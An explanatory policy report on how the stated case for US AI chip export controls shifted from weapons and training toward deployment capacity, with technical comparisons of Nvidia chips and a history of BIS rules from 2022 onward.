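# How the stated case for US AI chip export controls moved from training to deployment

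## What do the controls limit, and how does training a model differ from running one?

US export controls on AI chips are federal rules that require companies to get government permission before shipping the most powerful processors to China and some other destinations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and administers the controls, issued the first of them on 7 October 2022. They cover the chips that data centres use for AI, most of which come from the American company Nvidia, as well as computers containing those chips and the equipment for making the chips. BIS has revised the rules repeatedly, and the case for them has also changed, at least among the people who argue about them. In 2022 the arguments focused mainly on weapons programmes and supercomputers. In 2023 the main concern became the training of the largest AI models, and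 since 2024 analysts have increasingly discussed how many AI systems China can run. It is less clear how far the government's own reasoning has changed in the same way.

An exporter applies to BIS for a licence, stating what it wants to ship, where and to whom, and BIS decides under a review policy announced in advance. For advanced chips bound for China, BIS (2022) set a "presumption of denial", meaning applicants should expect a refusal. Elsewhere the decision depends on the buyer. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, worked through examples after the October 2023 revision and concluded that BIS would probably refuse to let an Nvidia H100 go to China but would probably approve the same chip for a French cloud company's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia. A high-end gaming chip bound for China needed only an expedited application. The controls also cover chips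 that foreign factories make with American equipment, so they apply to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's designs.

BIS has issued most of these measures as interim final rules, which take effect before the agency has considered public comments. When companies complained, BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. It added that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it act without first publishing a proposal.

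The main measures, in order of date:

- 7 October 2022: BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips, and for computers containing them, that go to China.
- 17 October 2023: BIS changes the technical thresholds to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to stay below them, and extends the controls to 43 more countries.
- April 2024: BIS revises and clarifies the October 2023 rules.
- 2 December 2024: according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS adds high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.
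- 13 January 2025: BIS issues the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries.
- 16 January 2025: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out further checks for the factories that make and package chips.
- April 2025: the government restricts sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip built for the Chinese market.
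- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports.
- July 2025: the administration reverses itself and agrees to license H20 sales to China.
- December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers.
- January 2026: BIS moves chips of the H200's class from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
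- 19 November 2026: BIS puts remote access (the use of chips in someone else's data centre, usually by renting them) under a licence requirement and formally rescinds the diffusion rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out.

### Training, inference and the ground between them

An AI model consists largely of weights, numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. In pre-training, usually the largest stage, software runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model, compares its prediction of each next token with the actual one, and uses the error to adjust every weight. Post-training then refines the model for conversation, coding or reasoning. Inference is running the trained model to produce output, without changing the weights.

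Training a model takes about three times as much computation per token as running it, which is called inference. Inference takes about two operations per weight to predict a token, one multiplication and one addition. Training also works backwards from the error, which takes about four more, for a total of six. But a developer pre-trains a model once and then runs it for every request from every user, so a chip shortage has different effects at each stage. During training, it delays the model or keeps it small. Once the model exists, the shortage limits deployment capacity, which is how much inference a country or company can run at once, and so how many users or AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) it can serve. Some analysts prefer to speak of an AI workforce, the number of agents that can work at the same time on a given stock of chips.

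Two developments have blurred this division of labour. One is test-time compute, the computation a model uses to reason before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, write out long chains of intermediate steps. More steps tend to give better answers but require more computation. Answering in 500 tokens after 20,000 tokens of reasoning means generating 41 times as many tokens as the answer alone, so the same chips can handle only about one forty-first as many questions. For these models, the supply of chips affects the quality of the answers as well as their number.

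Reinforcement learning is now a large part of post-training. The model writes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a programming task, a checker scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights so that successful attempts become more likely. For the chip, writing the attempts is the same work as answering a user, and only adjusting the weights is training in the older sense.

Chips can spend more than half of a "training" run on inference. Venkat Somala, in *Ban the H20*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk by a former staff member of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, estimates that chips use about 10% of their arithmetic capacity when they generate tokens and 30–50% when they train. Suppose that a developer uses every generated token once to update the weights, so that generation accounts for two of every eight operations. At 10% utilisation, those two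 take 20 units of time (2 ÷ 0.10), while the other six take 15 at 40% (6 ÷ 0.40). The exact share depends on the software and on the length of the attempts, but a share of roughly this size explains why the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counts inference chips among the tools for developing frontier models. Developers also use inference to produce synthetic data, which is text that models write for training other models.

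### Three measures of a chip

BIS compares chips by total processing performance, or TPP. To calculate it, one takes the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second for each length of number that the chip can handle, multiplies each speed by the length in bits, and keeps the highest result:

TPP = the largest value of (trillions of operations per second × bit length)

Multiplying speed by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of about 15,800. CSET notes that the speeds must be those for dense matrices. Nvidia's advertising often gives figures twice as high, which hold only for matrices in which half the entries are zero. BIS applies TPP up to the level of the circuit board, so that a manufacturer cannot escape the controls by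 splitting one large processor into several small ones. Since October 2023 BIS has also used performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits, to separate modern designs from old ones.

TPP is a good guide to pre-training, which is limited mostly by arithmetic. It is a poor guide to memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory, which often limits inference. A model produces its output one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For every token, the chip has to fetch all the weights from memory again, along with the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that grows with the length of the text. The arithmetic units wait for this data, which explains Somala's figure of 10%. New generations of chips have made the imbalance worse. Somala estimates that computing speed has tripled every two years, while memory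 has improved by a factor of only about 1.6.

Interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which chips exchange data, matters most for large training runs. Thousands of chips work on different parts of the data or the model and have to combine their corrections to the weights at every step, so slow links leave chips idle. Running a finished model, called inference, depends less on this bandwidth because one copy fits on a single chip or a small group of them, and separate copies don't need to communicate. Somala therefore argues that China's scattered collections of chips, though poorly suited to training a frontier model, can still be used for inference.

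The choice of measure affects which chips Nvidia can sell to China. In 2022 BIS controlled chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and interconnect bandwidth, and Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower links. The 2023 revision dropped interconnect bandwidth and added performance density, a change that the law firm Baker McKenzie describes as a response to buyers who combined many smaller chips into the equivalent of a restricted one. The new thresholds still did not cover memory bandwidth, and Nvidia used that omission in designing the H20.

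### The H100, the H20 and the H200

The figures below give Nvidia's specifications for the three chips and what they imply for a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is roughly the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B from 2024, and modest by 2026 standards.

| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPP | about 15,800 | about 2,400 | about 15,800 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB | 141 GB |
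| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| Days to train the model on 10,000 chips | 18 | 123 | 18 |
| Tokens per second for a single user, at most | 48 | 57 | 69 |
| Tokens per second for many users, at most | 14,100 | 2,100 | 14,100 |

The training figures follow from the rule of six operations per weight per token:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If 10,000 H100s run at 40% of their 16-bit speed, they perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and finish the training run in about 18 days. The H20 is slower by a factor of 6.7, so 10,000 of them need about 123 days. A buyer with enough money and electricity can instead use about 67,000 H20s, which have the same arithmetic capacity as 10,000 H100s. A ceiling on TPP therefore makes a training run of this size slower or more expensive, but does not by itself make it impossible.

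For inference, suppose the operator stores each weight in 8 bits, so the model takes up 70 GB. A chip serving one user has to read all 70 GB for each token, so its maximum speed in tokens per second is its memory bandwidth divided by 70 GB. The H20's maximum is 19% higher than the H100's, close to the 20% advantage that both Somala and the Institute for Progress report. Somala mentions small batches, an important qualification that the Institute omits when it writes that the H20 is 20% faster at inference.

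The reason is that a chip rarely serves one user at a time. Once it has read the weights, it can apply them to many requests together, which is called batching. Each additional request requires more arithmetic but no further reading of the weights. The H20's 8-bit arithmetic limits it to about 2,100 tokens a second from this model, which it reaches at about 37 simultaneous requests. Up to about 44 requests, the H20 produces more tokens than the H100. Beyond that the H100 produces more, and at its own limit, about 295 requests, it produces nearly seven times as much as the H20. The H100 also processes prompts faster. All the tokens of a prompt are known in advance, so a chip can process them in parallel. At full speed, a 10,000-token document takes an H100 about 0.7 seconds and an H20 about 4.7.

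Long texts pull the other way again. Each request in a batch brings its own key-value cache, which has to fit into memory beside the weights, and on a single chip this model leaves 10 GB free on an H100, 26 GB on an H20 and 71 GB on an H200. With long documents, or agents that work for hours, memory can run out well before arithmetic does. Software shifts the balance too. Somala notes that a technique of DeepSeek's, multi-head latent attention, shrinks the cache by more than 90%, and that this makes computing power the bottleneck again for short and medium-length texts. So it is too simple to call the H20 a better inference chip than the H100. It is better for small batches and may be better for long contexts, and it is much worse for prompts and for serving large crowds with short exchanges. (All the speeds above are ceilings; real systems fall short of them.)

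In early 2025, according to the Institute for Progress, Chinese companies had more than 1.3 million H20s on order. Those chips would equal about 194,000 H100s for pre-training, but about 1.55 million for generating text at small batch sizes. Someone worried about deployment would therefore count the same order as eight times larger than someone worried about training would. The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic and surpasses both other chips in memory, so it is the most valuable of the three for both training and deployment.

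### Four rationales

The same H100 can train models and run them, so a ban on selling it limits both activities, whatever the people who imposed the ban intended. Their intent therefore has to be inferred from what they said.

Four rationales recur in the debate. The military-use rationale is that the controls keep chips out of weapons programmes, military systems and surveillance. BIS relied on it in 2022, when it named nuclear weapons development, intelligence analysis and the tracking of citizens. The training rationale is that the controls stop or delay China's training of frontier models. These two overlap in practice. In 2023, BIS wanted to catch chips "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily). The deployment rationale is to limit how much AI China can run, even if its models are good. Somala makes a case of this kind in his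 essay, though he also thinks that inference speeds up the development of better models. The market-share rationale is an argument for selling. If Chinese and other buyers can get some American chips, they stay dependent on American technology and have less reason to build a rival industry.

Each purpose would suggest a different sort of rule. Wanting to keep chips from the Chinese armed forces is a reason to check who the end user is. Concern about training is a reason to limit computing power and large clusters, while concern about deployment is a reason to limit the total number of chips, their memory bandwidth and the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. A seller's argument supports a ceiling below which exports are allowed. But the design of a rule is weak evidence of its purpose, because most designs suit more than one. Requiring licences for rented chips, for example, would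 hinder both a company that wanted to train a model and one that wanted to serve customers.

The rationales also overlap in time. BIS wrote in the 2023 rule that China seeks advanced chips for the "development and deployment" of AI models with military value. The rule thus mentioned deployment, though only in passing, before most outside analysts took it up.

### What counts as the government's reason

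The best evidence of a rule's stated rationale is its preamble, the explanation an agency publishes ahead of the legal provisions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. BIS puts the rule's purpose on record there and also has to address objections. In October 2023 it answered 43 comments on 78 topics. Preambles are biased, though, because the law empowers BIS to act for national security and foreign policy. The agency will therefore describe a measure in those terms even if officials also had commercial or diplomatic motives.

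Press releases come next. They are official, but short and written for the news. BIS (2026), which announces the remote-access rule, gives one main reason for it, which is to stop anyone getting round the existing restrictions by renting computing power in a third country. It mentions neither training nor inference, and it calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, the administration's preferred term by then. It also describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale interprets this wording as a sign that agencies were split over whether to issue the rule at all. If that is right, the stated reason may be a compromise among officials who had different reasons.

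Speeches and testimony to Congress are often franker and more detailed than either. In a hearing, officials also have to answer questions they didn't choose. But one person's emphasis may not reflect the administration's policy, and it may be dropped when that person leaves office. It is strongest as evidence when it agrees with a rule text from the same period.

Law firms, think tanks and journalists can establish what a rule covers, what a chip can do and what effect a control is likely to have, sometimes better than the government does, but they have no authority to say why the government acted. Morrison Foerster, for instance, describes the controls since 2022 as an effort to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power with which they could "develop and deploy frontier AI models", for civilian as well as military use. That clearly states both the training and deployment rationales,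 and it goes well beyond BIS's press release on the same rule. CSET is more careful when it discusses the 2023 thresholds, and writes of what officials "may have worried" about. Advocates' work also needs careful reading, because it is easy to mistake an argument about what the controls should achieve for a report of what the government intends them to achieve.

When the government does what an outside group has asked for, it may have its own reasons. In the spring of 2025 the Institute for Progress urged BIS to stop the H20 shipments. It argued that inference had become critical to frontier AI and that Chinese buyers would probably put the chips into supercomputers in breach of existing rules. Shortly afterwards Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it to treat H20 exports as restricted. By the Institute's own account, the government cited the supercomputer rule.

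## What reasons did the US government give in 2022 and 2023?

In October 2022 BIS justified its new chip controls by citing what China's armed forces and police could do with advanced computers. It did not list the training of AI models among its reasons. When BIS tightened the controls a year later, it discussed training at some length, though still as a route to military power. The wording of the two rules and the intelligence reports that BIS cited both show this change. The limits on the chips themselves are harder to interpret.

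### The reasons of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security summarized its reasons in a press release of 7 October 2022, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. It said China used advanced chips and supercomputers to produce advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction; to improve the speed and accuracy of its military decisions, planning and logistics, and of its autonomous military systems; and, listed last, to commit human rights abuses.

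In the preamble to the rule, BIS gave the same reasons in more detail and in a different order. It began with military decisions and autonomous systems, and named radar, signals intelligence, jamming and "cognitive electronic warfare", in which software adapts to enemy signals without an operator's input. It then listed the calculations used to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Surveillance of citizens again came last. The order is poor evidence of which danger worried officials most, because the sentence that states the rule's purpose puts nuclear weapons development first.

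BIS also gave the promotion of human rights abroad as part of its legal basis for refusing licences. It controlled the chips under "regional stability", one of the standard grounds for control in the export regulations.

Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said in the press release that he wanted to keep technologies with military applications away from China's "military, intelligence, and security services". His colleague Thea Kendler said China wanted to become a world leader in AI by 2030 and was using its computing capabilities to track its own citizens and modernise its forces. Both officials spoke of particular users and uses, but the rule applied to all of China, including universities and internet companies.

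BIS linked its military concern to a country-wide ban by citing "military-civil fusion", a Chinese policy of removing the barriers between civilian research and business and the defence industry. In its 2023 response to commenters, BIS said this policy made it much harder for exporters and officials to identify sales that would serve only civil purposes. If so, a purely military concern can lead to a ban on sales to an entire country, and the ban's breadth doesn't prove or rule out a second motive, such as holding back Chinese AI in general.

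In the same rule, BIS tightened existing restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations, whose work matches the stated reasons fairly well. Seven are national supercomputing centres. Another is the National University of Defense Technology, which used American components to build the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers; US officials believed that China used these machines in work on nuclear explosives. Several others, including Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek, sell face or speech recognition products, which run trained models. The list omits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, which were likely buyers of chips for training large models, but this is weak evidence about BIS's reasons because BIS was choosing only among organisations already under restrictions.

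### The supercomputer control

Besides listing chips, BIS controlled what buyers did with them. Exporters need a licence if they know that a covered item will be used to build, operate or repair a supercomputer in China. BIS allowed no licence exceptions and announced a presumption of denial, except for certain users headquartered in the United States or friendly countries. One commenter objected that the control could block the sale of an ordinary laptop if somebody used it in a supercomputer. BIS replied in 2023 that its definition of a supercomputer had clear technical limits.

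The definition covers any computing system with a theoretical maximum of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, inside a space of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. The odd-looking volume is that of 400 equipment racks:

400 × 4 ft × 4 ft × 6.5 ft = 41,600 cubic feet

The space limit distinguishes a single machine from many computers in different places. BIS later confirmed that computers connected over long distances through the internet do not meet the definition.

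The choice of number formats fits the concern about weapons. Physicists usually simulate explosions and airflow with 64-bit numbers, because rounding errors build up over millions of steps. AI developers mostly train and run their models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. BIS thus described a machine for scientific calculation, and in a note to the definition it mentioned "scientific and engineering work". But large AI clusters qualify too, since the same chips can do both kinds of arithmetic. An H100 performs at most 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so the threshold corresponds to about 1,500 of them:

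100,000 trillion ÷ 67 trillion ≈ 1,500

A cluster of 10,000 H100s has more than six times the capacity needed to count as a supercomputer. The H20 is very weak in 64-bit arithmetic, but about 4,500 of them reach the 32-bit threshold, which became important in 2025. The definition doesn't depend on the software, so a cluster that answers chatbot users' questions counts in the same way as one that trains a model or simulates a warhead.

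BIS expected only about five extra licence applications a year from the supercomputer control, against 1,600 from the new entries for chips and the computers that contain them. The low figure may partly reflect exporters who would give up a sale rather than apply. It also suggests that officials expected the controls to work mainly through the list of chips.

### Sullivan's wider aim

Three weeks before the rule, the White House had announced a more ambitious goal. *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022) was a speech to a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit group concerned with technology and national security. Sullivan said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" for export controls, trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He argued that it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible"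 in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

Under a sliding scale, the government releases older technology as newer technology appears, so the gap stays roughly constant. If the government wants the largest possible lead, it can keep the limit fixed while American chips improve, and the gap grows. The chip controls have worked in the second way. In 2022 BIS set its limit on computing power at 4,800, just below the level of Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. The H100 already had more than three times the limit, and BIS kept the same figure in 2023.

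Sullivan's aim was broader than the rule's because he did not tie it to a particular use. BIS wrote about weapons, intelligence and surveillance. Sullivan grouped computing with biotechnology and clean energy, called leadership in each a national security imperative, and mentioned economic growth as well as military modernisation. He also had a more aggressive view of what export controls could do. He claimed that the restrictions imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, and concluded that such controls could harm adversaries and eventually weaken them on the battlefield.

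A government that wants the largest possible lead has a reason to deny chips both for training models and for running them. Sullivan mentioned neither activity, so his speech can support both of the rationales that analysts later developed, but only indirectly.

A commenter on the 2022 rule quoted Sullivan's speech as proof of a significant change of policy, and warned that the United States would struggle to keep such a lead if it acted alone and alienated its allies. BIS answered that Sullivan had been "previewing policy and related controls" and that the rule was consistent with what he described. In the same answer, BIS justified the rule by citing the "most sensitive national security activities" and human rights violations, and did not adopt the speech's broader aim as its own reason.

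BIS and Sullivan also used the idea of technological leadership differently. Citing the Export Control Reform Act, BIS wrote that national security requires the United States to lead in science and technology, and gave this as a reason to keep the controls narrow so that they would not harm American companies. Sullivan treated leadership as a reason to hold competitors back. The later shift in the official rationale therefore looks much smaller when compared with Sullivan's speech than with the BIS rule.

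### Frontier models in the rule of October 2023

Officials hardly changed their public explanation when they released the revised controls on 17 October 2023. The subtitle of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) gives the concern as "PRC Military Modernization". *Commerce Updates Chip-Export Restrictions*, a summary by the National Association of Manufacturers, quotes further official lines about chips "critical for military advantage" and the next generation of weapon systems. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the new measures closed loopholes and that she expected updates "at least annually", according to Skadden's *BIS Updates October 2022 Semiconductor Export Control Rules* (2023). None of these statements mentions that the training of AI models had become a concern.

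In the preamble, BIS made explicit a step that had been missing from its argument in 2022, that companies train advanced AI models on advanced chips and that these models can then improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance systems. It called "large dual-use AI foundation models" particularly problematic. A foundation model is a large, general model that developers adapt to many tasks, and it is dual-use if it has both civil and military applications. After a year of watching the first controls, BIS also reported that some chips they did not cover offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those they did.

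BIS also used concerns about training to decide which chips needed a licence. It introduced the revised limits under a heading about ensuring "ICs for AI training are controlled" (ICs are integrated circuits, or chips). It created a second tier for less powerful chips, arguing that a buyer with enough resources could still use them to train large AI systems. It also asked the public how to adjust the limits to exclude chips that would raise no concern about such training. By October 2023, the US government had openly stated that frontier training was a concern.

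The training rationale of 2023 extended the military-use rationale. BIS worried about how frontier models could be used in war, and its long list of examples included unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition, guidance for hypersonic weapons and cyberattacks. Officials thought training was the stage at which chips contributed most to these capabilities. BIS did not argue that a strong civilian AI industry in China would itself harm the United States.

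The intelligence that BIS cited changed in the same direction. In 2022 BIS quoted the 2021 annual threat assessment on China's nuclear arsenal, which US intelligence agencies expected to at least double within a decade. In 2023 it quoted that year's assessment on China's rapid progress in AI and in analyzing large data sets. The comparison isn't perfect, since the nuclear passage appeared in the part of the 2022 rule about chipmaking equipment, but BIS cited no comparable intelligence finding about AI in 2022.

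The argument still included running models. BIS mentioned deployment in passing, and it feared that AI models would make military decisions faster and more accurate, which they can do only while running. But BIS did not tie any chip limit to deployment or discuss how many copies of a model China could run.

A commenter pointed out that Chinese users could get round the supercomputer control by sending their work to data centres in other countries, possibly even the United States. BIS shared the concern, citing credible reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. It extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, but only asked for comments on ordinary cloud rental. Baker McKenzie summarises BIS's question as one about cloud access "to develop AI foundation models", so at this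 point BIS was considering rented chips, too, in terms of training.

Some commenters warned that Chinese suppliers would replace American ones, and that foreign manufacturers would redesign their products to avoid American parts. This later became the market-share case against the controls. BIS conceded that the restrictions might give Chinese companies an opening, but said it had focused on "key gateway items" that China needed but could not yet make. That defence depends on China's inability to make the items, and BIS promised to monitor the situation and asked for information about Chinese capabilities.

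### What the chip limits show about intent

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it reached 4,800 on the measure of computing power that BIS later renamed TPP and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second figure excluded transfers to "volatile memories", which include the fast memory beside an AI processor. An A100 reads its memory at more than 1,500 gigabytes a second, so if memory traffic had counted, practically every powerful AI chip would have exceeded the 600-gigabyte limit. Because of the exclusion, the limit measured only how well chips work together in large groups.

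The numbers closely match the A100, which has a TPP of 4,992 and links of 600 gigabytes a second. For China, Nvidia made the A800 and the H800, which kept the TPP of the A100 and H100 but had links of only 400 gigabytes a second. The table shows how the two rules treat the five chips, using Nvidia's specifications and performance densities calculated from each processor's area in square millimetres.

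| | TPP | Links between chips (GB/s) | Performance density | Above the 2022 limits | Above the 2023 limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | yes | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | no | yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | yes | yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | no | yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | no | no |

The H800 had more than three times the computing power set as the threshold in 2022, but its slower links to other chips kept it legal to sell. Slow links matter little for running models, so it was about as useful as an H100 for that purpose. A government that mainly wanted to limit how much AI China could run would probably not have allowed its sale. The 2022 limits make more sense as an obstacle to building large, closely connected machines, whether for training or for weapons simulations.

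The limit on links also has a commercial explanation. The RTX 4090, a gaming card that Nvidia put on sale in the same month, has a TPP of about 5,300 but no fast links to other chips. A limit on computing power alone would have stopped its sale in China, and BIS wanted to avoid unnecessary interference with trade. When BIS dropped the limit on links in 2023, the card exceeded the new threshold. The same revision introduced the expedited procedure for such chips, under which the exporter notifies BIS before shipping and BIS has 25 days to object.

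Using TPP and performance density together, BIS set three zones for data-centre chips in 2023:

- A TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92, puts a chip in the upper tier, where exports to China face a presumption of denial.
- Below that, a TPP of at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2, puts it in the tier that allows sales after notification.
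- Anything weaker or less dense falls outside both tiers.

The performance density threshold stops manufacturers from getting around a limit on TPP by splitting a chip into smaller ones. Suppose a manufacturer cuts an H100 into four equal chips. Each has a TPP of about 3,950, which is under 4,800, and a buyer can combine the four in a server. But each still has a density of 19.4, because computing power and area have shrunk in proportion, so all four remain in the upper tier. To leave the upper tier, the manufacturer would have to cut each chip's TPP below 1,600 or spread the same computing power over much more silicon.

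In one of its answers to commenters, BIS says the revised entry "retains" the data-transfer limit, but the new limits printed later in the same document do not use it. NAM also describes the new rules as based only on computing power. The legal text must take precedence, and Nvidia plainly relied on that text when it designed the H20.

The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, about 1% below the 2,400 threshold, and a performance density of 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. Since BIS no longer restricted chip-to-chip bandwidth, Nvidia could restore it to the H100's 900 gigabytes a second. Nvidia could sell the chip in China without a licence until the government began requiring one in April 2025.

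BIS set no limit on memory bandwidth in 2023, an omission that made the H20 attractive for inference. This is the best technical evidence that officials were thinking about training, but it is not conclusive. BIS had considered memory traffic in 2022, at least far enough to exclude it by name, but in 2023 it gave no reason for leaving memory bandwidth unrestricted. Exporters had complained that the original calculations were too complicated, and BIS had promised to simplify them, so it may have wanted fewer measurements.

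In 2023, BIS restricted the A800 and H800, which the 2022 rule had allowed, because they were good for training. The new rule also kept those chips from Chinese companies that wanted to run models. Leaving aside the H20, it therefore restricted deployment more than the 2022 rule had, even though its stated rationale was more clearly about training.

### Were the 2022 controls already about training?

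Only some of the evidence supports the account that the government set out in 2022 to stop China from training frontier models and turned to deployment later. The limit on links between chips made large training runs harder, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in the preamble that it wanted to limit China's ability to "further develop AI". In the press release, BIS also pointed to earlier restrictions on particular companies, which covered chips "essential for highly capable artificial intelligence applications".

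An H100 uses up to 700 watts and sits in a data centre, so nobody would normally build one into a missile or a jammer. It contributes to such weapons mainly beforehand, when engineers use it to simulate a design or train the software. A commenter on the 2022 rule said that Chinese military systems rely mostly on older and simpler chips. BIS accepted that this might be true of certain systems, but replied that advanced chips were critical for the most advanced weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, and for the supercomputers that help to design them.

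Many of the uses that BIS named in 2022 are uses of finished models. Police software that searches camera footage for a face runs a trained model, and so does a system that sorts intercepted messages or helps plan the movement of supplies. These systems can run in a data centre on the chips that BIS controlled. The weapons calculations are mostly conventional physics and involve neither training nor inference. Judged by its stated uses, the 2022 rule was at least as much about running AI as about training it.

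A technical note to the 2022 rule supports this reading. For some types of hardware, BIS counted the operations of basic computing units, such as artificial neurons, that contain "zero or more modifiable weights". Hardware whose weights cannot change can run a neural network but cannot train one. Under this definition, such hardware would still need a licence if it reached the limits, which would have been unnecessary if only training mattered.

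The timing also suggests that the original case was not specifically about training. BIS issued the rule nearly eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and training ever larger language models was not yet a prominent political issue. Officials wrote about access to "advanced computing", a phrase broad enough to cover training, inference and simulation, and there is little sign that they saw a need to choose among these uses.

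Frontier training did not become the government's standard explanation for the controls, even after October 2023. In the spring of 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security clarified the revised rules and summarized their purpose in *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*. Officials again listed military decisions, electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence, jamming and the surveillance of citizens, almost exactly as they had in 2022, and mentioned neither training nor frontier models.

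## Why did the argument turn to deployment in 2024 and early 2025?

In the ten months after BIS's spring 2024 clarification, analysts outside the government began to defend the chip controls on new grounds. They argued that even if Chinese companies trained good models, the companies would not have enough chips to run them for many people.

Lennart Heim, a specialist in computing power and AI policy, was early to make the deployment argument, but in a 2023 interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, he described the controlled chips as ones "used in data centres for AI training". In a comment to BIS that December, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, Heim and Egan (2023) wrote that people commonly associate rented computing power with the "development and deployment" of frontier AI. Deployment appeared there only as part of a stock phrase. It became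 a separate argument after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 and DeepSeek matched them four months later.

### Reasoning models and the demand for chips

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 with a chart showing that its scores on a difficult mathematics test rose when OpenAI spent more computation on reinforcement learning, and also when the model spent more on each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, reproduces the chart and cites a November 2024 Reuters report in which unnamed employees of leading AI companies said that much larger pre-training runs were bringing only modest gains. Ord leaves open whether pre-training had reached its limit or was only growing more slowly. In either case, a company that improved its models by letting them reason for longer would need more chips after training had ended.

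A rough calculation shows how much more. Ord assumes a model of about GPT-4's class, with a trillion weights, ten trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. At six operations per weight per token for training and two for inference, inference catches up with pre-training once the model has produced 30 trillion tokens:

(6 × 10¹² × 10¹³) ÷ (2 × 10¹²) = 3 × 10¹³ tokens

A service that gives 100 million answers a day, at 1,000 tokens per answer, generates 30 trillion tokens in 300 days. If the model reasons for 20,000 tokens per answer, the service reaches that total in 15 days.

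In about December 2024, Heim discussed the consequences of reasoning models for export controls with Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, in the ChinaTalk interview *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. Heim did not think these models had replaced the older argument about training. Larger pre-trained models also tend to reason better, so he expected companies to keep needing chips for both training and deployment.

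### The December 2024 control on memory

On 2 December 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that HBM makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the HBM market. BIS could apply the controls to the Korean companies because they use American chipmaking equipment. According to CSIS, the main target was Huawei, the Chinese company that designs Ascend AI chips and was buying most of its HBM from Samsung.

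BIS measures this memory by bandwidth density, which is a stack's transfer rate in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres. The threshold for control is 2, according to the law firm Covington, and the country-wide ban begins at 3.3, according to CSIS, because BIS created a licence exception for memory between the two figures. An early HBM2 stack that transfers 256 gigabytes a second from about 92 square millimetres has a density of 2.8, so a supplier can still ship it to China under strict conditions, which rule out sales through distributors. A newer HBM3 stack, at 819 gigabytes a second from about 110 square millimetres, has a density of 7.4 and faces a presumption of denial. Suppliers had until 31 December to comply, which gave Chinese buyers four weeks to stock up. In 2023, BIS had cited the risk of stockpiling to explain why it had not delayed the first controls.

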